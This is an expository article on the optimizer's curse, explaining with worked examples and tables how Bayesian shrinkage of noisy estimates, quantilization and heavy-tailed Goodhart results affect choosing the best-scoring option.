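# The optimizer's curse and Bayesian shrinkage as an alternative to quantilization

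## Why the option with the best estimate disappoints

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the option with the highest estimated value to be worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. It affects any agent that picks the option with the highest estimate and expects to get that much value. The agent could be a company ranking investment projects, a charity ranking programmes, or software ranking plans of action. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and argued that decision analysts and management scientists did not understand it well.

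Smith and Winkler consider a case in which a team of analysts recommends an innovative investment with a large positive expected value. The analysis looks fair, but the executive who has to decide is sceptical. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, a short popular account, repeats the case and says the executive has good reason to be sceptical. Even honest, careful analysts would produce estimates that disappoint, for a purely arithmetical reason.

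### The choice problem

Suppose an agent must pick one of n options. Each has a true value V, which is how good the option is by the standard the agent ought to serve. The agent cannot observe V, but it can compute a proxy U, an estimate or score, for each option. Smith and Winkler think of V as the figure an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. In their illustration, a $50,000 consulting study produces the estimates, while calculating the true values might cost millions. The error is X = U − V, so a positive error means that the agent has overestimated the option.

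When outcomes are uncertain, V is itself an expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Even a well-estimated option can therefore turn out badly through bad luck. Unlike the optimizer's curse, such luck averages out over many decisions.

The estimates U are unbiased if their errors average zero for any fixed set of true values V, that is, if E[U | V] = V. A naive maximizer is an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate and takes that estimate at face value.

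The prior is the agent's probability distribution over the options' true values before it sees any scores. The posterior is its distribution over those values after it takes the scores into account. The average of the posterior for a given option is that option's posterior mean. To compute the posterior from the prior, the agent needs an error model, which is a joint probability distribution over true values and errors.

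A base distribution, written γ, is easy to confuse with a prior. It is a distribution over the options, based on how often some trusted process would pick each one. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, gives the example of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. A plan that people almost never try would have a low probability under that base distribution, whereas the prior covers beliefs about how good the plan is, such as that it is probably mediocre.

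### Three options worth nothing

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, each with a true value of zero. The agent's estimate of each option has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one, so each estimate is unbiased. The agent chooses the option with the highest estimate.

Even if every estimate is right on average, the estimate for the option the agent picks tends to be too high, because the errors help decide which option wins. A positive error moves an option up the ranking and a negative error moves it down, so the winner is disproportionately likely to have a positive error. In this example, the errors alone determine the winner, since the options are equally good. The estimate for the chosen option would be right on average if the agent picked before looking at the scores, say by always taking the first option on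 the list.

Suppose an agent chooses among three options whose true values are all zero, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate falls below some level x only if all three do, so if F(x) is the probability that one estimate falls below x, the probability for the highest is F(x)³. A single estimate falls below zero half the time, so all three do one time in eight, and the highest exceeds the true value seven times in eight. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the agent is disappointed on average by 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. If the errors have a standard deviation of $10 million, the expected disappointment is $8.5 million.

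More options make the disappointment worse, because each one adds another chance for an extreme error. Smith and Winkler computed the figures for up to ten options, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates exact values up to 200. The figure for 1,000 is half the expected range (highest minus lowest) that Rick Wicklin reports in SAS's *The asymptotic expected value of the range for normal data*.

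| Number of equally good options | Expected disappointment (in standard deviations of the error) |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The growth slows as options are added. Going from 10 options to 100 adds 0.97, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.73. With normal errors, the expected maximum never exceeds the square root of 2 ln n, which grows very slowly. The expected maximum can grow faster if the errors follow a different distribution.

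### The general result

Neither the bell curve nor the equal values are essential. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a proof that assumes only unbiased estimates. Let a be the option with the highest proxy score and b the option with the highest true value. Then

U(a) − V(a) ≥ U(a) − V(b) ≥ U(b) − V(b).

The first inequality holds because b is at least as good as a, and the second because a scored at least as high as b. If the true values are held fixed, b is the same option whatever the errors are, so its estimate is unbiased and the right-hand side averages zero over the errors. The left-hand side, which is the agent's disappointment, must therefore average zero or more. Leaving ties aside, it averages more than zero if there is any chance that the errors push another option ahead of b.

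The size of the disappointment depends on how far apart the options' true values are. Smith and Winkler took three options with true values −Δ, 0 and +Δ and again gave each estimate a standard normal error. The figures below come from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to* "The Optimizer's Curse", because a simulation mistake made the disappointment figures in their 2006 paper wrong.

| Separation Δ | Expected disappointment | Probability of picking the best option |
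| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The curse fades as the gaps between options grow relative to the noise, since the agent then picks the best option nearly every time and that option's estimate is unbiased. But it fades much more slowly than the paper's original figures of 0.22 at Δ = 1 and 0.05 at Δ = 2 suggested. Those old figures still appear elsewhere, for instance in Ben-Haim's notes.

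The old numbers appear to measure how far the winning estimate exceeds the value of the best option, not disappointment, which is how far it exceeds the value of the option the agent picked. At Δ = 1, the winning estimate averages about 1.22. The best option is worth 1, but the agent picks it only 73% of the time, so the value it receives averages about 0.68. Average disappointment is therefore about 0.54. Of this, 0.22 is the amount by which the winning estimate exceeds the value of the best option, and 0.32 is the value the agent loses by sometimes choosing a worse option.

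The average disappointment also depends on how the errors are correlated. In another of Smith and Winkler's examples, two options have the same true value, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the agent picks it, so the average disappointment is half the fixed amount. If the errors always agree, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the disappointment averages zero. If they always disagree, the agent always picks an estimate that is too high, and the disappointment is the whole amount. Smith and Winkler expect errors to usually be positively correlated in practice. For example, rival plans for developing one oil field may all rest on the same guess about how much oil is in the ground. An error in that guess raises or lowers the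 estimates for all the plans together, so it doesn't favor any of them.

### Bias, rivals and the history of the idea

The optimizer's curse is different from ordinary bias. If a proxy overrates every option by 10, subtracting 10 from each score removes the bias and leaves the ranking unchanged, but the curse remains. An auditor who could compare every estimate with its true value, including those for rejected options, would then find errors that average zero and might judge the process sound. Among the chosen options alone, the estimates would be too high on average. In practice, people mostly see results only for the chosen options, so they may conclude that their analysts inflate the numbers. Smith and Winkler suggest that the curse may be one source of decision makers' scepticism about such analyses.

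They trace the problem to conditioning. The estimates are unbiased given the true values, which means that for any fixed true value V, the estimate U is right on average. But when the agent chooses, it knows U and not V. It needs an estimate that is right on average given the observed scores, and an estimate that is unbiased in the usual statistical sense need not meet that requirement.

Oil companies ran into a close relative of the problem decades earlier. In 1971 three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, published *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations*, which coined the term "winner's curse". According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, their task was to prevent a repeat of a lease sale in which the company had bought everything it bid on and strained its budget for a couple of years. They hypothesized that the highest bidder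 for a tract tends to be one who has overvalued it. Even if a company's estimates were correct on average across all the tracts it bid on, its estimates for the tracts it won would be too high. *On Competitive Bidding* later examined the hypothesis with a formal model and found that it holds much more generally than for oil and gas. Thaler (1988) recommends demonstrating the curse by auctioning a jar of coins to a class. The average bid will very probably be well below the value of the coins, and the winning bid above it.

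The winner's curse occurs in auctions where several bidders estimate the value of one prize and the most optimistic bidder wins it. In the optimizer's curse, a single agent estimates the value of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate. The mathematics is much the same, since both involve the maximum of several noisy estimates. The practical problem differs because a bidder has to think about how others will bid, while a lone chooser only has to account for its own errors.

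Others had come close to the single-chooser version before 2006. *The Optimizer's Curse* cites a 1974 note by K. C. Brown on an apparent bias in revenue estimates for capital investment projects. It also takes the term "postdecision surprise", meaning the realized value minus the estimate, from a 1984 article by J. Richard Harrison and James March. The statistician Andrew Gelman independently reached a similar result with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu in 2007, for decision trees with many separate two-way choices. Gelman (2026) explains in *The optimizer's curse* that picking the better-looking branch at each point may be sensible, but adding up the estimated payoffs of those branches overstates the value of the whole tree. On this account, the curse biases the forecast but need not make the decision a bad one. Bastani et al. (2026) describe the same mechanism in *False Promises in Data-Driven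 Decisions* for policies derived from data, because when one model both selects and evaluates the decisions, nothing corrects the errors that made those decisions look good.

### The curse as one kind of Goodhart effect

Writers on AI safety often encounter the optimizer's curse as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these breakdowns into four kinds, and the optimizer's curse belongs to the regressional kind. The paper models the metric as the goal plus normally distributed noise, which in the present notation is U = V + X. Selecting for a high U selects partly for a high V and partly for a high X, so the true value of an option with a very high score will predictably be lower than the score. The paper calls this the simplest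 Goodhart effect, and also the most fundamental because it affects every inexact metric.

The other kinds involve more than noise:

- Extremal: selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when the wind exceeds the speed that an instrument can measure properly.
- Causal: the agent intervenes in a way that breaks the link between proxy and goal, as when a teacher raises students' grades by altering the records.
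- Adversarial: other agents with goals of their own respond to the metric, as in the story of the people who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

The three-option example covers only regressional error. It assumes that errors at the top of the ranking come from the same distribution as errors elsewhere, which is false in cases of extremal Goodhart.

Smith and Winkler propose correcting the estimates. An agent combines each score with a prior, which pulls unreliable scores down further than reliable ones, and then chooses the option with the highest posterior mean. This agent, a corrected maximizer, still makes a definite choice, and its forecast is right on average if its prior and error model are right. Ben-Haim objects by asking where those probability distributions come from. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed another remedy, quantilization. A q-quantilizer ranks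 the options by proxy score and draws at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, which limits the expected harm from errors that nobody has modelled. It needs no error model, but it does need a base distribution that is safe on average, and it deliberately passes up some of the options that score best. Comparing the two remedies means asking whether an agent with an error model good enough to correct its estimates still has any reason to choose at random, and what an agent should do when it has no such model.

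## Correcting the estimates with a prior

An executive who distrusts a glowing forecast still has to decide how much to lower it. Smith and Winkler propose calculating the adjustment by finding each option's posterior mean, then ranking the options by it, an approach they call "disciplined skepticism". An agent often has to learn the prior from data, but the logic is easiest to follow when the agent knows how both true values and errors are distributed.

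### The formula for normal errors

Suppose an option's true value V has a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ². The error X has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ², and it is independent of V. Suppose also that the options are independent of one another, so that the agent can treat each one separately. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of V given the score U is proportional to the prior density at V times the density of an error of size U − V:

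exp(−(V − m)² / 2τ²) × exp(−(U − V)² / 2σ²).

The exponent is quadratic in V, so the posterior is normal too, and its mean lies where the density peaks. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives (V − m)/τ² = (U − V)/σ². Solving for V gives

posterior mean = m + s(U − m), where s = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

A score can be far from the prior mean because the option is unusual or because the estimate is wrong. The variance of the scores is τ² + σ², and s is the share of it that comes from real differences between options. The agent attributes that share of the gap between U and m to the option and the rest to error. When estimates are very noisy, even a mediocre option can easily get a high score, so a high score is weak evidence that an option is good, and the agent should move only slightly from its prior.

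| Error standard deviation, as a multiple of the prior's | s | Posterior mean for a score 10 above the prior mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 8 above |
| 1 | 0.50 | 5 above |
| 2 | 0.20 | 2 above |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1 above |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 above |

The shrinkage factor s depends only on the ratio of the two spreads. Suppose estimates are typically off by $10 million. The correction barely changes a score when projects' true values typically differ by $100 million (s = 0.99), but it moves the score almost all the way to the prior mean when they differ by $1 million (s = 0.01). The correction also raises scores that are below the prior mean, because an option that looks terrible has probably been underestimated.

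### Why the corrected maximizer is not disappointed

The proof holds for any distributions, normal or otherwise. Write M(a) for the posterior mean of option a given the whole list of scores, and let a* be the option with the highest M. Which option that is depends only on the scores. Once the agent has the scores, a* is therefore a fixed option, and its expected true value is by definition its posterior mean:

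E[V(a*) | scores] = M(a*).

Averaging both sides over all possible lists of scores gives E[V(a*)] = E[M(a*)]. The agent forecasts M(a*) and receives V(a*), so its average disappointment is zero. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that works through Smith and Winkler's paper, sets out the argument in four lines.

The proof does not rely on a* having the highest posterior mean. An agent that took the second-best option, or the first in alphabetical order, would also receive on average the posterior mean of whatever it took. This answers one reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, who objected that adjusting the estimates only produces new estimates, so the agent faces the same problem again. The highest posterior mean is still the maximum of several uncertain numbers, but the posterior mean already takes every score into account, and knowing which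 option came out on top adds no information. For the same reason, the formula has no term for the number of options. With independent options and a known prior, a score of 10 needs the same correction whether there are two other options or two thousand.

Corrected estimates are biased in the usual statistical sense. For a fixed true value V, the normal formula gives an estimate that averages m + s(V − m), which is too low for any option whose true value is above the prior mean. With m = 0 and s = 0.5, an option worth 2 gets a corrected estimate of 1 on average. The agent can accept this bias because it doesn't know V and has to choose based on the estimates. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, make the same point about scientific results. An unbiased estimate is correct on average before anyone sees the data, but researchers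 who then single out the statistically significant findings will overestimate effects on average. The overestimation is worst in studies with little power to detect a real effect.

The averaging step also shows that the correction does not make decisions worse on average. For any set of scores, the option with the highest posterior mean has a posterior mean at least as high as that of the naive maximizer's pick. Its true value, averaged over all possible scores, is therefore at least as high. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds this result because Smith and Winkler do not address it explicitly.

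### Three options again

In the earlier example, all three options were worth zero. Suppose instead that each true value and each error is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have variance 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of three standard normal draws averages 0.85, so the highest score averages 0.85 × 1.41, or about 1.20.

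A naive maximizer expects 1.20 on average. Since s = 0.5, the corrected maximizer halves the winning score and expects 0.60 on average. The winner's true value also averages 0.60, because real quality and luck contribute equally to the scores. Both agents choose the same option here, but the correction removes the naive agent's average overestimate of 0.60.

In a single decision the scores might be 1.8, 0.4 and −0.9. The posterior means are then 0.9, 0.2 and −0.45, each with a posterior standard deviation of 0.71. The agent picks the first option and should expect a value of 0.9, but the true value could be well above or below that, and there is about a 24% chance that the second option is better.

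As before, part of the naive agent's disappointment is value lost by sometimes choosing a worse option. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) calls this loss regret. The best of the three options here is worth 0.85 on average, so the naive agent's disappointment of 0.60 splits into 0.35 of excess forecast and 0.25 of regret. The corrected agent's forecast for the option it picks is correct on average, but it has the same regret of 0.25 because the scores do not contain enough information for it to pick the best option every time.

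### What the proof assumes

The proof of the no-disappointment result treats the posterior mean, which the agent computes from its model, as equal to the actual average of the true values. It therefore requires that true values and errors follow the distributions in the model.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* illustrates the requirement with a puzzle. If the prior is very wide, s is close to 1 and the corrected maximizer behaves almost exactly like the naive one, yet only the corrected one is supposed to be free of the curse. If true values really are that spread out, though, the naive maximizer is barely affected, because the curse fades as the gaps between options grow. With three options and errors of standard deviation 1, the naive maximizer's average disappointment is 0.60 when the true values have a standard deviation of 1, and 0.08 when it is 10.

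The correction is too weak when the agent's prior is wider than the real spread of true values. Suppose true values have variance 1 but the agent believes the variance is 4. It uses s = 0.8 instead of 0.5, so it forecasts 0.96 on average but still receives 0.60, a disappointment of 0.36. An agent that believes the variance is 0.25 makes the opposite mistake, forecasting 0.24 and receiving 0.36 more than that on average. According to the blog post, the first mistake is probably the usual one, since ignorance tends to make people's priors too wide.

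The agent must also condition on all the scores together when the options have something in common. Suppose three options share a single unknown true value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1, and each score has its own independent error of variance 1. An agent that halves each score separately will, on average, forecast 0.42 for the winner and receive zero. An agent that conditions on all three scores would treat the differences between them as pure error and give every option the same posterior mean, three quarters of the average score. That forecast averages zero, which matches the average value the agent receives.

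An agent without a prior it trusts can still get an unbiased forecast by splitting its evidence. If it has two independent sets of unbiased estimates, it can choose with one set and take its forecast from the other. Errors in the second set had no influence on the choice, so they average zero for the chosen option. The decision is worse, however, because it uses only half the evidence. Suppose each score in the three-option example were the average of two equally noisy measurements. Choosing on one measurement would yield an average value of 0.49 instead of 0.60.

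Berman and colleagues tested a related method, cross-fitting, in simulated experiments with two treatments. Among the methods they compared, cross-fitting was best at removing bias when the treatments were equally good. When the treatments differed greatly, the uncorrected estimate did best. They recommend the uncorrected estimate for minimizing regret whenever the treatments really differ, because it uses all the data to pick the winner.

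### Why the best choice is not a lottery

The corrected maximizer picks one option outright. It could instead pick at random, giving option i a probability p(i). A random device carries no information about the true values, so given the scores the lottery is worth

p(1)M(1) + p(2)M(2) + … + p(n)M(n).

This is a weighted average of the posterior means, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and it equals the largest only if all the probability falls on options that tie for first place. With the posterior means above, picking the first option is worth 0.9, a coin toss between the top two is worth 0.55, and an even draw among all three is worth about 0.22. Ben-Haim also values a randomized mix of options as the sum of their values weighted by their probabilities.

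The inequality holds for every list of scores, so it also holds on average. No rule that uses only the scores, even a random one, has a higher expected true value than choosing the option with the highest posterior mean. *AISC team report* (2023), from an AI Safety Camp project, likewise concludes that maximizing expected utility is always optimal if an agent's beliefs about the true utility function are well calibrated.

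The argument applies to a single decision by an agent that cares about expected true value. Randomizing can be worthwhile if the agent will use what it learns from the results in later decisions, or if someone else can exploit a predictable choice.

### How shrinkage differs from caution

Correcting estimates with a prior can lead to different choices than risk aversion, although both mark down high, uncertain estimates. A risk-averse agent will give up some expected value to avoid uncertainty, while the corrected maximizer always picks the option with the highest posterior mean. It would choose an option with a posterior mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 10 over a near-certain 4. Uncertainty about an estimate affects its choice only by changing the posterior mean. For estimates below the prior mean, the correction is upwards, which no penalty for risk would produce.

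An agent can both be risk-averse and shrink its estimates. Smith and Winkler allow V to be an expected utility instead of an expected amount of money, in which case V already reflects the decision maker's attitude to risk. The estimates of V still contain errors, so picking the highest one leads to disappointment.

Subtracting a fixed penalty is a cruder correction. In the three-option example, the agent could subtract 0.60 from every winning score. Its forecasts would then be right on average, but nearly every individual forecast would be wrong, too high after a very high score and too low after a modest one. The table compares this rule with the posterior mean and with a pessimistic lower bound, set here at one posterior standard deviation below that mean.

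| Winning score | Posterior mean | Score minus 0.60 | Pessimistic lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.51 |
| 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| 3.0 | 1.50 | 2.40 | 0.79 |

These differences can change a decision. Suppose the agent could turn down all three options and take a sure payoff of 1. If the winning score is 1.8, the fixed penalty lowers the estimate to 1.2, so the agent would accept the winner. The posterior mean is only 0.9, so the agent should take the sure payoff.

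A lower bound describes how bad things could plausibly be, so as a forecast it is too low on average, by 0.71 in this example. Ben-Haim proposes a related rule for people who cannot supply the probabilities that Bayes' rule needs. The agent sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the option whose estimate could be furthest wrong, relative to its typical error, and still meet that minimum. Suppose the minimum is 8, and one option has a score of 10 with a typical error of 1 while another has a score of 14 with a typical error of 4. The first score could be too high by 2 typical errors and still meet the minimum, and the second by only 1.5, so the agent picks the first.

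A corrected maximizer needs a prior to choose between the two options. If the typical errors are standard deviations and the prior has mean 12 and standard deviation 4, the posterior means are about 10.1 and 13, so it picks the second option. If the prior mean were zero instead, the posterior means would be about 9.4 and 7, and it would pick the first. Ben-Haim's rule does not use a prior, so it can be applied when that information is missing, but it ignores good prior information when it is available.

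### The claim that Bayes beats the curse

Muehlhauser's 2011 post introduced many readers interested in AI safety to this remedy, which it calls "rather straightforward". In one of its hypothetical examples, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell receives a complex analysis that gives astronomical expected value to an intervention that reduces existential risk from AI. Muehlhauser advises combining the analysis with an appropriate prior.

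Under the normal formula, that scepticism can become very strong. Suppose an estimate is 1,000 prior standard deviations above the prior mean, and the standard deviation of its error is also 1,000 prior standard deviations. Then s is about one in a million, and the posterior mean rises by only a thousandth of a prior standard deviation. This result depends heavily on the normal prior, under which astronomically good options are all but impossible.

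*Robust Delegation* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), a MIRI essay on how an agent can build successors it can trust, makes the corresponding claim about Goodhart's law. It calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat: "just use Bayes!" According to the essay, a Bayes estimate removes predictable disappointment because it allows for the noise in the proxy and shifts towards typical values.

The noise in their example is far from normal. True values have mean 0 and variance 1, and each score is exactly 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. A score of 9 means that the option is worth either −1 or 19. A value of 19 would be 19 standard deviations from the mean, so the posterior mean is almost exactly −1. Similarly, a score of −8 almost certainly means that the option is worth 2. The prior lets the agent remove nearly all the noise, which improves its choices as well as its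 forecasts. Demski and Garrabrant warn that this will not always happen, since a Bayes estimate has no information about the option beyond the score and the prior.

Even this early claim came with two conditions, which they kept when they repeated it in *Embedded Agency* (2019). Bayes estimates often take too much computation in the cases that matter. They can also be trusted only if at least one of the hypotheses the agent considers is true, an assumption called realizability. Demski gave up the claim later in 2019, in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, largely because of the second condition.

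## When the correction changes the choice and when it changes only the forecast

In the three-option example, where every score was equally reliable, the corrected maximizer picked the same option as the naive one but expected less from it. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, where every score was off by exactly 10, the correction changed the choice too, because an option that scored −8 was a better bet than one that scored 9.

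If the options are independent and one rising curve converts every score into a posterior mean, the option with the highest score also has the highest posterior mean, so the correction changes only the forecast. Among independent options, the correction can change the choice only if different options have different curves or the shared curve slopes downwards somewhere.

### Equally reliable scores

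Suppose all options share the same prior and the same error distribution, and errors are independent of true values. If the error density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never bends upwards, then the curve never slopes downwards, whatever the shape of the prior. The normal density is log-concave because its logarithm is a parabola that opens downwards. The uniform, logistic and Laplace (two-sided exponential) densities are also log-concave.

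For example, when errors have a standard normal distribution, an option with true value v needs an error of 5 − v to score 5 and an error of 6 − v to score 6. Raising the score from 5 to 6 multiplies the likelihood of v by exp(v − 5.5). This factor grows with v, so the higher score shifts posterior weight toward higher true values and raises the posterior mean. An error density is log-concave if and only if the factor never falls as v rises, whichever two scores are compared.

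When the errors are normal, the slope of the curve equals the posterior variance of V divided by the variance of the error. This follows from Tweedie's formula, which *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (Cunningham, 2026) applies to this kind of problem. The slope is never negative because variances can't be negative. With a normal prior, the slope is the constant s from the shrinkage formula.

With other log-concave errors, the curve can flatten out. If the prior is standard normal and the errors are Laplace with scale 1, whose tails shrink like e^(−x), the posterior mean never rises above 1, however high the score. It is barely higher for a score of 20 than for a score of 10. The corrected maximizer still loses nothing by picking the top score.

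In all these cases the correction cannot improve the choice among the listed options. It matters only when the agent compares the winner with an option that isn't on the list, such as a sure payoff, or decides how much to spend on the winner.

### Scores of unequal reliability

A company may have ten years of data on one project and a consultant's guess about another. Each option then has its own shrinkage factor, so a high but unreliable score can end up below a modest, reliable one after shrinkage.

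Suppose true values have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4. Option A scores 10 with an error variance of 36, so s = 4/40 = 0.1 and its posterior mean is 1.0. Option B scores 4 with an error variance of 1, so s = 4/5 = 0.8 and its posterior mean is 3.2. The naive maximizer takes A, expecting 10 but receiving 1 on average, while the corrected maximizer takes B and receives 3.2 on average. A would need a score above 32 to beat B, which is about five standard deviations above the mean for scores with A's error variance.

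Unreliable scores lead to worse choices in a long list, because they take up most of the top ranks. If 1,000 options have scores as reliable as B's and another 1,000 have scores as unreliable as A's, the highest reliable score averages about 7.2 and the highest unreliable one about 20.5. The naive maximizer therefore almost always picks an unreliable option and receives about 2. The corrected maximizer picks from the reliable group and receives about 5.8.

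Unequal priors can also reverse a ranking. If s = 0.5 for both options, an option with a prior mean of 0 and a score of 6 has a posterior mean of 3, while one with a prior mean of 4 and a score of 5 has a posterior mean of 4.5.

In a 2012 paper, *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu applied similar reasoning to people. A blog post, *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, describes their two models. Both simulate agents whose skill is usually close to average.

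In one model, agents go through repeated trials, and each success makes the next one more likely. More successes indicate more skill when this feedback is weak, but when it is strong, the agents with the most successes are less skilled on average than those with somewhat fewer. Highly skilled agents do well without luck, but moderately skilled agents are much more common, and some of them get the most successes because of an early lucky streak. The other model replaces the feedback with random noise and produces similar results.

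The same blog post reports a 2023 study by Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol that looked for this pattern in Swedish data. They compared men's scores on a cognitive test for military conscripts with their earnings around age forty. Average ability rose with earnings up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off, and dipped slightly among the very highest earners. That fits Denrell and Liu's models, but family advantages could produce the same plateau, and a cognitive test measures only part of what makes someone good at a job.

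In the example of options A and B, the agent knows which score is unreliable. Someone looking at a list of top performers usually doesn't know whose results owe most to luck, and has to infer it from the results. Because of that inference, an option with a higher score can have a lower expected true value than one with a lower score, even if every option has the same prior and the same error distribution.

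### Scores that are too good to be true

Cunningham gives an example from online experiments. A measured effect of +2% with a margin of error of 1% is persuasive, but an effect of +50% with the same margin suggests someone set up the experiment wrong. Sampling noise could not produce such a result, and real effects that large are very rare, but configuration mistakes can produce almost any number.

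Statisticians have studied this kind of inference for decades as the problem of outliers. Cunningham traces it to a 1961 paper by Bruno de Finetti, *The Bayesian Approach to the Rejection of Outliers*, which gives a simple example of an agent following Bayes' rule who discounts an extreme observation.

When the prior and the error are both normal, the posterior mean moves a fixed share of the way from the prior mean towards the observation, however extreme the observation is. If the error distribution has a heavier tail than the prior, a large error explains a sufficiently extreme observation much better than an extreme true value does, so the agent largely ignores the observation and returns to its prior. If the prior has the heavier tail, the agent believes the extreme observation instead of its prior.

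In *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) review the conditions for each outcome, from a single observation up to models with many parameters. They warn that the theory does not yet cover models as complex as those statisticians routinely use. In *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes*, Andrade and Omey (2012) describe the usual modelling strategy of giving the less credible source the heavy tail, so that conflicts resolve in favour of the more credible source.

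#### A worked example with contaminated errors

The curve can turn downwards even without an unusual error distribution. Suppose true values are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. For 99% of options, the error is also normal with mean 0 and variance 1. For the remaining 1%, the estimate is much less reliable, and the error has a standard deviation of 100. The agent knows these proportions but cannot tell which options have the unreliable estimates.

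Variances add, so scores with ordinary errors have a variance of 2, and scores with bad errors have a variance of 10,001. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an option with score U has an ordinary error:

odds = (99/1) × √(10,001/2) × exp(−U²/4 + U²/20,002) ≈ 7,000 × exp(−U²/4).

The bad errors start with long odds against them, but the exponential term soon overwhelms the factor of 7,000. If r is the probability that corresponds to these odds, then

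posterior mean = r × U/2 + (1 − r) × U/10,001.

An ordinary score deserves to keep half its value, and a bad one deserves almost none.

| Score | Probability that the error is ordinary | Posterior mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1.50 |
| 4 | 99.2% | 1.98 |
| 5 | 93% | 2.33 |
| 6 | 46% | 1.39 |
| 7 | 3% | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.08% | 0.004 |

The posterior mean peaks at about 2.33, near a score of 5, and falls almost to 0 by a score of 8. At a score of 6, the posterior is a nearly even mixture of two possibilities. Either the option is excellent, with a true value around 3, or its score is meaningless and its true value is probably near 0.

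The two agents now choose very different options. Among 1,000 such options, about ten have bad errors, and one of those ten almost always has the highest score. That top score averages around 150, and the naive maximizer, which picks it, receives about 0.015. The corrected maximizer passes over the implausibly high scores, picks the option whose score is closest to 5, and receives a little over 2.

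This improvement comes from knowing the shape of the error's tail, and knowing only the variance would not have been enough. The error's overall variance here is about 101, and an agent that put that figure into the formula for normal errors would shrink every score by the same factor and still choose the option with a score of 150. Mistaken beliefs about the tail's shape can lead to bad choices.

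#### Curves from other error distributions

*AISC team report*, from AI Safety Camp, plots the posterior mean against the proxy for several error distributions. In one set of plots, each option's error is normal with its own standard deviation, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 0.3. The mixture of these errors is heavy-tailed because a few options have very large standard deviations. As the proxy score increases, the posterior mean rises at first, then falls back towards the prior mean at very high scores. This happens both when true values are standard normal and when they are uniform between −0.5 and 0.5.

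The team's strangest curve, which they called "Goodhart's rollercoaster", came from errors that clustered around −1, 0 and 1. If true values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, a score of 0.4 probably belongs to an option worth about 0.4. A score of 0.6 probably belongs to an option worth about −0.4 with an error near 1. The posterior mean therefore rises and falls several times as the score increases, so an option with a modestly higher score can have a lower expected value even when the scores are far from extreme.

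### What happens as selection grows stronger

These examples raise the more general question of how much true value an agent gets by demanding ever higher scores. Two limit theorems by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa answer it for independent errors. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) explains the intuition, and a technical appendix, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, contains the proofs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) restates both theorems.

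The theorems concern E[V | U ≥ t], the average true value of options that score at least t, as the threshold t rises. Both assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean.

#### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. The theorem for heavy-tailed errors has two further conditions:

- X is subexponential. For two independent errors, P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) tends to 2 as x grows. When the sum of two errors is enormous, a single enormous error is almost always responsible.
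- The tail of V is much lighter than the tail of X. For some p > 1, the ratio t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) tends to 0.

Under these conditions E[V | U ≥ t] tends to E[V] as t grows. Options with extremely high scores are worth no more on average than options picked without looking at the scores, which Thomas and Kwa call catastrophic Goodhart. Lognormal and power-law errors are subexponential, so the theorem covers a normal V with either kind of error.

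The proof divides the possible values of V into four regions, using a function h(t) that grows without limit, but very slowly:

- V below −h(t): such values are rare, and the error would have to exceed t by even more to compensate.
- V between −h(t) and h(t): the error has to exceed t − V. A heavy tail is so flat at that distance that this is almost equally likely for every V in the region. Passing the threshold therefore reveals almost nothing about V.
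- V between h(t) and t − h(t): both the value and the error must be fairly large, which is far less likely than a single huge error.
- V above t − h(t): the value alone nearly reaches the threshold, but an error that does so is far more common.
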